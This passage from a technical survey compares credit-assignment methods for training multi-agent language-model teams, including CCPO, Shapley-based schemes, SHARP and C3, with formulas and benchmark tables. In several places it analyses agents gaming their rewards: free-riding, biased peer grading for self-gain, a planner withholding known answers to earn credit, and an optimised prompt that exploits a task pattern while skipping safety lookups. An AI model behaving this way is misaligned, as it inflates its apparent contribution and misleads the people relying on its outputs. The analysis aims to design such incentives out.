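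Agents have a reason to talk just to raise their scores when they can earn credit without making anyone better informed. This is possible when a judge rewards visible self-correction or when a request earns full credit before anyone replies. CoSIR limits the second problem by giving no credit for a request that is already pending, but none of its behaviour measures counts how many questions agents asked or how many answers they used.

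Li and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a judge that starts from the final result and works backwards, so that a polished step that made no difference earns little credit. The judge would still have to estimate which steps mattered. In a method called SEPO, agents grade one another, so the teammates make that estimate instead. Rerunning the team from a given message measures that message's effect directly but takes more computation.

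## Credit by removing an agent: CCPO, peer grading and Shapley values

One way to estimate what an agent contributed is to leave it out and see how the rest of the team does. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CCPO. Its main test uses two agents with separate weights. A thinker reads a mathematics problem and writes out its reasoning, and a solver reads the problem and the reasoning and gives the answer. In some untrained pairs, the solver was more accurate alone than with the thinker, yet a team reward would give both agents the same credit.

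### Leaving out the thinker

For every run, the trainer also has the solver answer the problem without seeing the thinker's reasoning. The thinker's credit is

Δ = R_joint − R_solo

The credit for the reasoning is +1 if the solver succeeds only with it, −1 if the solver succeeds only without it, and 0 otherwise. This is a difference reward whose default action is an empty message.

The trainer cannot leave out the solver in the same way, because then nobody would answer. The solver instead gets a mixture of two scores,

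g × z_joint + (1 − g) × z_solo

where z_joint and z_solo are the joint and solo results, each standardised by its running mean and standard deviation. The weight g is 1/(1 + e^(−μ/σ)), with μ and σ the running mean and standard deviation of Δ. The solver's score is thus meant to depend more on the joint result when the thinker has been helpful. In practice g stays close to one half. If the thinker raises the success rate by five points and σ is 0.5, g is 0.52.

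The two results in the mixture come from separate answers, one joint and one solo. If the update covers only the joint answer, the solo score is noise, because a lucky solo answer is no evidence of the joint one's quality. If the update also covers the solo answer, the solver also learns to work alone. The published formula gives one advantage per run and doesn't specify which answers the update covers.

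### The same goal with different noise

Li and colleagues argue that Δ discourages free-riding because a thinker that makes no difference gets no credit. But they also prove that replacing R_joint with Δ leaves the thinker's average update unchanged. This is because the solver's solo answer does not depend on what the thinker wrote, so R_solo is only a baseline.

Suppose the solver succeeds 60% of the time alone or with a useless plan, and 80% of the time with a careful plan.

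| Thinker's plan | Average team reward | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Useless | 0.60 | 0 |

Δ lowers the reward for both plans by 0.60, so the useless plan now earns nothing. The gap between them is still 0.20, and only that gap affects which plan training favours.

Subtracting the solo result can change the noise, and usually reduces it compared with a raw reward and no baseline. But GRPO already subtracts the group average, and here subtracting the solo result as well adds noise. The solo answer is a fresh sample, so its random variation adds to that of the joint answer instead of cancelling it. Making the gap twice its standard error takes about 40 runs of each plan with the team reward and 88 with Δ. In the earlier example of a writer and a checker, the difference reward reduced noise because both of its terms used the same draft.

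Suppose all four joint runs in a group succeed, but only two of the four solo answers do. Every run gets the same team reward, so that reward produces no update. Under CCPO, the two runs paired with a failed solo answer get an advantage of about +0.87 and the other two get about −0.87, although the thinker's text did not cause the difference.

CCPO also reshapes Δ before the update. This affects only how much different problems count, with less weight on those where the solo result is uncertain, and does not change the thinker's goal on any one problem. CCPO standardises Δ with the running statistics, squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 with a tanh function, and then standardises again within each problem. The tanh treats the step from −1 to 0 differently from the step from 0 to 1, but a joint success still earns the thinker more than a joint failure, whatever the solo answer is. On any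 one problem, the thinker's expected shaped reward therefore rises with the team's success rate and depends on nothing else it does. If the solver alone always fails a problem, or always solves it, the last standardisation makes the thinker's advantages identical to those under a plain team reward.

So CCPO gives the thinker no stronger incentive to work than a team reward does. It could still reduce idling by accident, through different noise or the solver's mixed score, but the argument about undeserved credit would not explain the reduction.

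### Leaving out a vote

Removing an agent works better in a vote, where it requires no extra generation. Li and colleagues also trained three agents that answer independently and vote. To calculate a voter's credit, the trainer deletes that voter's answer and counts the remaining two.

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and a tie counts as a failure. If the other two voters agree, deleting the third changes nothing, so its credit is 0. If they disagree, it gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, a right answer therefore gets 2p(1 − p) more credit than a wrong one, where p is the chance that each of the other voters is right. The average difference is the same under the team reward, but the baseline now uses the other voters' actual answers, which removes some of the noise they add. With p at 0.7, telling right answers from wrong ones takes about 6 runs of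 each, compared with 8 under the team reward.

The paper describes two ways to turn this credit into an advantage. The first reshapes the credit in the same way as for the thinker. The second divides the team's advantage among the voters in proportion to their positive credits. This second rule discards a lot of information because it produces updates only after narrow wins. When the vote fails, deleting an answer can only leave the result the same or improve it, so no voter has positive credit and no voter learns from the failure. Unanimous successes produce no update either.

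On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 43.5% with the team reward and 45.0% with removal credit, a difference of ten questions out of 651.

### CCPO's scores

Li and colleagues use ReMA as the team-reward baseline for the thinker and solver. Each cell gives the per cent accuracy with ReMA, then with CCPO. Scores shown as a dash in the paper count as zero.

| Test (problems) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
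|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (500) | 60.0 → 61.0 | 51.8 → 53.4 | 75.4 → 77.6 | 78.0 → 79.4 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 13.6 → 14.7 | 16.5 → 20.2 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 26.8 → 27.9 |
| Gaokao2023en (385) | 43.9 → 41.6 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 58.7 → 57.4 |
| AMC23 (40) | 20.0 → 35.0 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 42.5 → 52.5 |
| AIME24 (30) | 6.7 → 0 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 16.7 → 13.3 | 20.0 → 10.0 |
| AIME25 (30) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 6.7 |
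| Net change in problems solved, of 1,257 | +3 | +23 | +16 | +4 |

CCPO scores higher than ReMA on MATH500 and MinervaMath with all four models, and lower on AIME24 with all four. The large swings on AMC23 come from a few problems; the fall from 57.5 to 45.0 is five. A score on MATH500 has a standard error of about two points, so none of the four gains there is convincing alone, though all four favor CCPO. Overall, CCPO seems slightly better than ReMA, but another training run could erase the difference.

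CCPO also uses more computation, because the solver must produce an extra answer for each run. Li and colleagues trained CCPO and ReMA for one pass through the data and report that CCPO took slightly longer. They did not give ReMA the extra time, for example by sampling more runs per problem.

The CCPO paper tests whether the solver ignores its partner by replacing the trained thinker's text with a blank. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with the 1.5B Qwen model, from 53.4% to 52.0% with Llama and from 77.6% to 76.0% with the 7B Qwen model. The thinker was therefore contributing something, but there is no such test of the ReMA teams, whose thinkers may have contributed just as much. With the two larger models, CCPO's solver working alone also scored slightly above ReMA's complete team (52.0% against 51.8%, and 76.0% against 75.4%). Much of CCPO's gain may therefore come from a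 better solver rather than from a thinker that contributes more.

### Grades from a partner

A trainer could also skip the removal test and ask the agents who contributed what. Each agent would grade itself and its partner, and the trainer would use the grades to adjust each agent's share of the team's credit by up to a fixed limit.

If two agents' credit weights add up to one, raising one agent's weight lowers the other's. Suppose each weight starts at 0.5 and grades can move it by at most 0.1. After a success with an advantage of +0.58, honest partners who did equal work get 0.29 each. If one of them marks the other down as far as the limit allows, it gets 0.35 and its partner gets 0.23. The harsh grade does not change the result of that run, but it weakens the training signal for a partner who did well. If the same weights divide the blame after a failure, an agent instead benefits from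 exaggerating its partner's part in the result.

With two agents, no grading rule of this kind can avoid the conflict. If an agent's grades cannot affect its own weight, they cannot affect its partner's either, because the two weights add up to one. With three or more agents, each could divide a fixed portion of the credit among the others, so its grades would not affect its own share.

Agents can learn to grade unfairly for their own benefit if training updates the grades they give as well as the text of their solutions. If it updates only the solutions, harsh grades are not rewarded, and biased grading is just a source of error. In both cases, capping the adjustment limits the damage, because a success still counts in favour of both agents as long as both weights stay positive.

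### Shapley values with two agents

The Shapley value is a more principled way to divide a team's result. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the opening example, the writer succeeds 60% of the time alone and 76% with a careful checker. A checker alone has nothing to check, so it scores 0.

| Order of joining | Writer adds | Checker adds |
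|---|---|---|
| Writer, then checker | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Checker, then writer | 0.76 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The two Shapley values add up to the team's 0.76. Credit by removal uses only the case in which the agent joins last, so it gives the writer 0.76 and the checker 0.16, a total of 0.92. The Shapley value also handles duplicated work better. If either of two workers could have found the answer alone, removing one changes nothing, so credit by removal gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives them one half each.

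But a fair division of credit is not necessarily a good training signal. The checker raises the team's result by 0.16 but receives only half of that. If careful checking carries a penalty of more than 0.08, the checker earns more by free-riding, as in Holmstrom's model.

Shapley values can reward an agent for making the team worse. Suppose the writer changes its style so that its success rate alone rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but its success rate with the checker falls from 0.76 to 0.74, perhaps because its drafts are now harder to read. The writer's Shapley value rises from (0.60 + 0.76)/2 = 0.68 to (0.70 + 0.74)/2 = 0.72, because half of it depends on how well the writer does alone. Its removal credit would fall from 0.76 to 0.74, matching the drop in the team's success rate.

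### When models are told their share

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) states the payoffs in the prompt to test whether language models act on a divided reward. One option in a partner's task is unsafe, and only the model being tested can look up which. The lookup costs the model a fee, plus 0.35 that it could have earned on its own task. If it does the lookup, the team succeeds and receives 1.0, divided in shares that add up to one. The lookup benefits the team throughout the experiment, but it benefits the model only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee.

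Three of the five models followed their own share closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never made a lookup when it would lose 0.05 by doing so, and always made one when it would gain 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra looked up the answer in none of 405 cases just below the break-even point and in 404 of 405 just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 switched near the same point but still helped in 15% of cases just below it. Claude Fable 5 almost always helped, including in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own reward, although it understood the payoffs. Muse Spark 1.1 also helped most of the time, but more often when its share was large.

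These models were reacting to stated payoffs, not learning from them, so the experiment does not show what training on Shapley values would do. It does support the economic account of free-riding, because the models that held back did so when helping had a private cost and their share did not cover it. Neither condition applied to ReMA's reasoner.

Malenfant also found that a team can score higher without cooperating more. In a version where both agents were models, an optimiser rewrote Muse's prompts to raise the overall score. The team's success rose from 22% to 100%, but lookups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts exploited a pattern in the tasks: the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one variant and to zero in another.

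The proposed remedy, CREDIT, scores a lookup by comparing complete runs with and without it. It uses pairs of tasks that look identical but have different unsafe options, so agents cannot rely on visible clues instead of asking. Prompts optimised this way kept the agents asking under all three patterns. The paired tasks probably matter more than comparing runs, because they remove a shortcut from the training tasks that changing the baseline could not remove.

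### SHARP: one removal at a time

Exact Shapley values are expensive, because the trainer needs a result for every possible subset of agents. Three agents have 8 subsets and nine have 512. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), therefore tests only the removal of one agent at a time. A planner gives subtasks to workers, which search the web or run code, and all of them share weights. To score a worker, the trainer hides its reply and lets the planner answer again. The credit is

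R(full run) − R(run with that worker hidden)

This method uses removal credit and does not average over the orders in which agents could join the team, although it is called "Shapley-based". It loses Shapley values' fair division of credit but avoids the conflict in the writer example. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its removal credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.

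The baseline argument also applies to the workers. The team's result appears in both of the first two terms, and removal only adds a baseline, so the goal is the same as with a team reward. This holds only if the hidden worker has no effect on the rest of the comparison. Text elsewhere in the run that already reflects its reply can bias the result. The noise may well fall, because the comparison keeps the planner's earlier text and the other workers' replies, whereas CCPO's solver starts afresh.

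The planner's credit does change the goal. It is a bonus proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Useless workers lower this average, whereas Kimi's bonus for starting workers rewarded even useless ones. But the planner earns the bonus only when it would have failed without its workers. If it already knows an answer and writes it down before delegating, the answer remains when the worker is removed, and the bonus is zero. The planner can therefore earn more by leaving what it knows out of its notes. This follows from the formula, but the paper reports no such behaviour.

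The main comparison is with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on a team reward. All scores are percentages for 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

| Training | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, untrained | 38.2 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
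| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

SHARP leads MATPO by 1.75 points on average, a relative gain of 5.7%. The paper's headline gain of 14% over multi-agent methods is relative to the average score of four other systems, one of them untrained. More than half of SHARP's lead over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, the only one of the four tests that SHARP also trained on. The MuSiQue test has 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, about the size of SHARP's lead on that test.

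In an ablation on MuSiQue, credit for the planner alone raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, credit for the workers alone raised it to 48.0%, and using both raised it to 50.8%. *Who Deserves the Reward?* interprets this as synergy between the two, but on 200 questions the first two gains amount to one or two more correct answers each.

The trained planner also seems to use its workers a little better. The share of workers whose removal would turn a success into a failure rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share whose removal would turn a failure into a success fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. Removing any one of the remaining 83% made no difference to the outcome. Some of these workers were probably useless, but others may have duplicated another worker's work or confirmed a conclusion the planner had already reached. Removing one worker at a time can't distinguish these cases.

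One of the paper's examples of a harmful worker suggests another weakness of removal credit. The question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reports that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answers accordingly. With the worker hidden, the planner guesses "Democratic-Republican". Since the paper counts the worker as harmful, the answer key must have accepted that guess. Removal credit measures an agent's effect on the score, so a wrong answer key can make an accurate worker look harmful.

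The removal tests roughly double training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained team uses about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. *Who Deserves the Reward?* does not compare this method with a team-reward run given twice the training time, so it is unclear whether removal was the best use of the extra computation.

### From agents to messages

A single credit for an agent still covers everything it wrote, including useless messages. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing each agent's Shapley value among its messages. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

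A judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it advances or works against the agent's overall contribution. Message t of an agent with k messages and Shapley value φ then receives

φ × (1/k + λ(sₜ − s̄))

where sₜ is the message's label, s̄ the average label of that agent's messages, and λ a setting of at most one half. Suppose an agent has a value of 0.30 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ at 0.5, they receive 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05, which add up to 0.30. An agent cannot raise this total by writing more messages, as it could under MAPPA.

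To save computation, Yang and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. They also claim that an agent cannot increase its share by sabotaging others, because sabotage shrinks the total. The writer whose drafts became harder to check is a counterexample, because its share rose by 0.04 even though the total fell by 0.02.

When a run fails, there is no credit to divide, so the proposal is to find the first message that put the team off course. A judge checks the run up to its midpoint, then keeps halving the search range, which takes about five checks for 32 messages. The trainer pairs the faulty message with a better one and trains the model to prefer the better one. Later attempts to repair the mistake can still earn credit. But the search reliably finds the first error only if the run stays off course afterward. If a teammate repairs the first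 error and another agent makes a second one, the search may find only the second.

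## Credit by rerunning the team from one message: C3

Removing an agent tests whether the team needed it, but not whether a different message would have been better. A trainer can test that by going back to the point where the agent wrote its message, substituting another and letting the team finish. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, call this method C3. C3 runs the counterfactual that COMA's critic only predicts. It scores a message by its effect on the team's result, whereas CoSIR scored the facts in it.

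### Four messages from one point

C3 treats a run as a series of decision points, at each of which one agent reads a context and writes a whole message.

1. The trainer freezes a copy of the current model, runs the team with it and records everything the agents read and write.
2. At a decision point, it samples n alternative messages from exactly the same context.
3. It resets the team to that point, inserts alternative j and lets the later agents finish. It does this cⱼ times and averages the rewards, which gives Q̂ⱼ.
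4. It subtracts the average reward from the other alternatives' continuations, and the difference is the advantage for every token of message j.

As a formula, with the sums over all the alternatives k other than j,

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − (Σ cₖQ̂ₖ) / (Σ cₖ)

This example uses the writer and checker again, with made-up results. The writer's draft is wrong. The trainer samples four replies from the checker, and the writer responds to each one four times.

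| Checker's message | Successes out of 4 | Average | Average of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the faulty line | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Gives an input that fails | 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| Asks the writer to look again | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| Approves the draft | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

A difference reward with "approve" as its default would also show that returning the draft was right. C3 goes further by favouring the more useful ways of returning it. C3 leaves each message out of its own baseline because subtracting the average of all four, 0.5, would shrink every credit by a quarter.

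The credits are still noisy, because four continuations are a small sample. If a single return has variance σ² once the message is fixed, and every alternative gets c continuations, a credit has noise variance

σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c) = σ² × n / (c(n − 1))

With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the message's own average contributes σ²/4 to the credit's variance and the average of the other 12 runs contributes σ²/12, for a total of σ²/3. For a team that succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, so the credit has a standard deviation of 0.29, and the two middle credits in the table could easily be due to chance.

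Splitting the sixteen continuations between two alternatives, with eight each, would reduce the noise variance to σ²/4 but allow only one comparison. Using eight alternatives with two continuations each would raise the variance to 0.57σ². In six untrained teams with two to ten decision points, Chen and colleagues observed noise 0.90 to 1.07 times what the formula predicts.

C3 scores a message by how the whole run ends, so a checker gets credit for advising the writer in advance, even if that leaves fewer errors to catch. This also avoids the conflict over advice in the opening example. With AT-GRPO's coder and tester, C3 could distinguish useful tests from permissive ones, because the team would finish a run from every candidate test.

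### What the record must contain

C3's credit is unbiased (right on average) if the record contains everything that affects how the run continues. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases.

- **Recorded:** the trainer logs tool results, memory and decisions about who acts next, and restores them when it resets the team.
- **Resampled:** something random, such as a search result, is drawn afresh from its true distribution. This adds noise but no bias.
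- **Hidden:** something that affects the outcome is neither recorded nor resampled, and there is no guarantee.

C3's teams meet the condition by design, because each prompt consists of the problem, earlier messages and fixed text. An agent that edits a database or reads a live website may not meet it, since restoring the prompt does not restore the database or the site. Avalon-M1's organisations would be especially hard to rewind, because the trainer would have to restore their files, running programs, message board and the time left before the limit.

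*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that when some of the state is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from a log of text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses copy A of a database half the time and copy B otherwise, for a reason missing from the log, and always succeeds. Two situations would produce this log. In one, A always works and B works only on the occasions when the agent picks it, so choosing A over B is worth +½ on average. In the other, A and B are swapped, so choosing A is worth −½.

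Zhang also notes that feeding recorded text back into a model does not exactly restore its internal state. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting differences are close to zero on average, so they act mostly as noise. The survey describes C3 as using a language model to guess how the run would have gone, but in *The Trace Is the State* the later agents actually carry out the run.

### Deleting a message instead of replacing it

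C3 compares a message with others the agent might have written, whereas credit by removal, as in the CCPO method of Li and colleagues, compares it with an empty message. The empty message gives the next agent a prompt that it would hardly ever get in a normal run. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs cannot remove the resulting shift in credit.

Suppose the checker's replies to one wrong draft lead to success half the time on average, and an empty reply leads to success a quarter of the time. A reply that always works gets a credit of 0.50 against the checker's average and 0.75 against an empty reply. A reply that never works gets −0.50 and −0.25. Deletion, which uses the empty reply as the baseline, therefore adds 0.25 to the credit of every reply at this decision point without changing their order.

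Like any baseline, such an offset leaves the average update unchanged. But each point has its own offset, so the offsets matter when a trainer compares credits from different points, for example to find the weakest agent or to divide a fixed amount of credit.

To measure the offset, Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message on 150 problems in an untrained team of three. They focused on 52 problems where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled alternatives had different success rates. The offset on those problems averaged 0.20 in absolute value, though some of that must be sampling noise because each estimate rests on few runs. The signed average was only +0.02. Deleting the plan therefore hurt on some problems about as much as it helped on others, and the plan barely raised the average success rate even where it had the most influence.

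### Reruns against a learned critic

A critic that could predict the value of each message would remove the need to rerun the team. Chen and colleagues tested this with an untrained two-agent team running on Qwen3-4B, in which a reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an actor writes the solution. They sampled four plans for each of 500 problems and had the actor write four solutions from each plan. They trained the critic on 400 of the problems and tested it on the other 100.

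For the test problems, they ran 16 fresh continuations of every plan as a reference and compared rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Ranking of the four plans | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| C3, from 4 continuations per plan | 0.69 |
| Learned critic | 0.29 |
| A second reference, from 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

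C3's rankings of the plans match the reference rankings almost as closely as a second reference's do, so even a perfect method could hardly score much higher. The comparison covers only problems where the rankings contain differences, which is 79 of the 100 for C3 and the critic. Retraining the critic on up to four times as much data did not close its gap with C3.

The result is weaker evidence about critics in general. This critic was a small text encoder, trained on 1,600 plans in the main comparison, that had to predict whether each plan would lead a much larger model to the right answer. A critic as large as the agents might do better. C3 also used 16 new continuations for every test problem, while the critic used none. Still, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found a similar weakness in single-agent critics trained with PPO on simulated household and shopping tasks. Far from the end of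 a run, they ranked pairs of actions little better than chance.

### Ten agents deep

Reruns work less well with distance too. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message in half and ranked the messages once with each half. Reliability is their name for the average rank correlation between the halves. In the table, "signal" is the variance of the alternatives' true success rates, and "noise" is the variance of an average over four continuations.

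| Untrained team | Decision points | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner and actor | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Reasoner and actor, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Reasoner, actor and verifier | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Chain of five agents | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

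The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, while the signal falls by a factor of about 25. The signal falls partly because the ten-agent chain starts with a reader that only restates the problem, so its alternative messages differ little. But the three-agent team starts with the same reasoner prompt as the two-agent team, and its reliability is still only 0.16, probably because the verifier can redo the work, so the quality of the plan matters less. Reliability therefore depends on what the later agents do with the message as well as on the number of agents.

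In a deep hierarchy, the top agent's instructions pass through many other agents before anything is scored. A reliability of 0.01 means that two sets of reruns rank those instructions in nearly unrelated orders. The credit is still right on average, so its errors would cancel over enough tasks, but on any one task it is almost useless for identifying the best instruction. The variances in the table imply that matching the two-agent reliability would take around 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two. Human supervisors trying to find which instruction caused a failure would have the same problem. In schemes such as HCH, rerunning the tree from one subquestion would therefore give an unbiased answer, but it might take very many reruns to make that answer reliable.

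The number of messages needed to credit every agent also grows faster than the length of the chain, because every rerun from an early point includes all the later agents. With four alternatives at each point and four continuations of each, a two-agent chain requires 24 messages per problem and a ten-agent chain requires 760.

A weak signal can be inconvenient but correct. If a later agent repairs any bad plan, a better plan would not have changed the result, so C3 gives it no extra credit. Sloppy workers in the teams of Zeng and colleagues likewise went uncorrected because the synthesizer repaired their output. C3 measures each message's effect on the team's score more precisely, but it does not reward good work that does not affect the score.

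In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that scoring individual steps from few runs can give rare, lucky actions too much credit and make training unstable. Their method shrinks credit estimates that rest on little evidence. A trainer using C3 could similarly shrink estimates at decision points where the two halves disagree, although Chen and colleagues did not try this.

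### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained the reasoner and actor with shared weights and compared C3 with two baselines. MAGRPO applies GRPO to complete team runs and gives every message in a run the same advantage, so it uses only a team reward. MAPPO is PPO with a central critic that predicts the result from all the agents' inputs.

Each method had eight finished runs per problem. The baselines ran the team eight times from the start, while C3 sampled two plans and four solutions from each plan. C3 compared the plans by the average success of their solutions, and compared each solution only with others from the same plan. A correct solution from a poor plan therefore got a positive advantage if others from that plan failed.

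The table gives accuracy in per cent under two limits on message length. The last two columns are for the longer limit, and the average covers MATH500, Minerva-Math, AMC23 and AIME.

| Training | MATH500, 512 tokens | MATH500, 2,048 tokens | Average of four tests | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 88.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 64.2 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 64.0 | 213.6 |
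| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 120.0 |

C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO with the 512-token limit is an average over five training runs per method, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1 points. On the three other tests under this limit, the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

With 2,048 tokens, C3's lead on MATH500 shrinks to half a point. These figures come from one training run per method, and MAGRPO's accuracy is from step 250, before its training diverged. By the end of training, MAGRPO's answers were reaching the length limit and its accuracy on MATH500 was 1.9%. C3 does best on AMC23, at 81.1% against MAPPO's 78.3%, but that test has only 40 problems.

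Even the untrained team scores 88.5% with the longer limit, so running out of space at 512 tokens seems to lower scores a lot. C3 may have scored higher at that limit mainly because it trained the agents to be brief. This is an inference, and a score for the untrained team under the short limit would help to check it.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the credit given to the reasoner. C3 changed how both plans and solutions were compared, and no version changed only one of the two. MAPPO also divided each message's advantage by the message's length, which C3 did not do. Similar divisions changed what agents learned in both ReMA and the workflows of Zeng and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, but not whether training with C3 changed how often the reasoner idled or the actor ignored it.

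C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because solutions in its tree share plans. Two plans and eight solutions make ten messages, 37.5% fewer than the 16 in eight separate runs. In a three-agent team, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO and also led on MATH500.

### Counting rewards instead of tokens

C3 looks less efficient when scoring results takes most of the resources. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares C3 with its own method, which sorts each agent's messages into categories and uses regression to estimate how much each category adds to the team's reward. The method then samples continuations to see how later agents would react, but it scores them with the fitted formula, so they need no further reward calls.

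In simulated teams of 16 agents, where the exact credits were known, C3's squared error was about twice COSAC's but only a fifteenth of the error under a team reward. Deshmukh and colleagues then gave every method the same number of reward calls for training. In teams of ten, C3 learned worst of the four methods. Its reward fell short of the best possible by 0.273 on average, compared with 0.125 under the team reward and 0.102 with COSAC. C3 had used reward calls on reruns, which left fewer for updates.

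The result was the same with four small language models answering science questions. To stay within the budget, C3 started from two runs per step instead of eight and continued each alternative only once. When the reward required the agents to agree on the right answer, C3 reached a final score of 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the team reward and 0.91 for COSAC. The test was small, with only ten questions in all and each team trained on just one.

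The two papers limit different resources. In mathematics, checking an answer costs almost nothing and generating text is the main expense, so C3's tree saves money. If every result needs a judge, a robot or a long simulation, the reruns may cost more than accurate credit is worth.

### Learned critics on longer tasks

A study from January 2026 makes the case for critics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, trained pairs of agents that work in parallel and get feedback between turns. Their main method, CoLLM-CC, has a central critic that reads both agents' histories and is about as large as the agents. At turn t, both agents receive the advantage

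δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

where rₜ is the reward in that turn, V the critic's prediction of the rewards still to come, h the joint history and γ a discount on later rewards. The advantage is positive when a turn goes better than the critic expected. The next table compares CoLLM-CC with MAGRPO and with a version that gives each agent its own critic. The scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

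| Task | Turns | MAGRPO | Critic for each agent | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Writing introductions | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Writing programs | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building words in Minecraft | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house in Minecraft | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

On the programming task, where rewards are sparse, the central critic finished only slightly ahead of MAGRPO but needed about 2,000 steps instead of 5,000. Its largest lead was on the Minecraft task of building words, although each Minecraft task had only eight training and two test examples. Separate critics did worse on the longer tasks, probably because each one receives a single agent's history while the other agent keeps changing.

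MAGRPO was at a disadvantage on long tasks because it branches again at every turn. With two agents, four turns and four samples per turn, it would need 680 messages for one problem. Liu and colleagues therefore cut it to two samples per turn, which takes 60 messages but makes the estimates noisier. C3 can avoid this growth by running each continuation to the end without branching.

The two studies mostly do not conflict, because they used critics for different tasks, and a critic can be useful for one but poor at the other. CoLLM-CC uses its critic to identify which turns went well, but both agents in a turn get the same credit, so it is still a team reward, only spread better over time. Chen's ranking test used a critic to pick the best of four messages by one agent. CoLLM-CC was also compared only with sampled team returns, not with C3.

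The results differ on short tasks with sparse rewards. In the programming task, the central critic did at least as well as MAGRPO, while in Chen's mathematics team, MAPPO scored five points lower than MAGRPO. The most likely reasons are MAPPO's much smaller critic and its division by message length, though the tasks also differ.

Neither study compares reruns with a large critic on a long task, where both have known weaknesses, but work on single agents offers some guidance. *T1* (2026), which trained an agent on long command-line tasks, used PPO with a full-size critic instead of GRPO. On hard tasks, all the runs in a GRPO group often failed, so the model learned nothing from them, and every group had to wait for its slowest run. *FOCUS* (2026) combines the two approaches by rerunning the agent only from the points where the result should improve the critic most. With the same amount of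 generated text per step, it scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, 7.2 points more than the best alternative. In a team, the same idea could reserve reruns for the messages where the critic's estimates are most uncertain.
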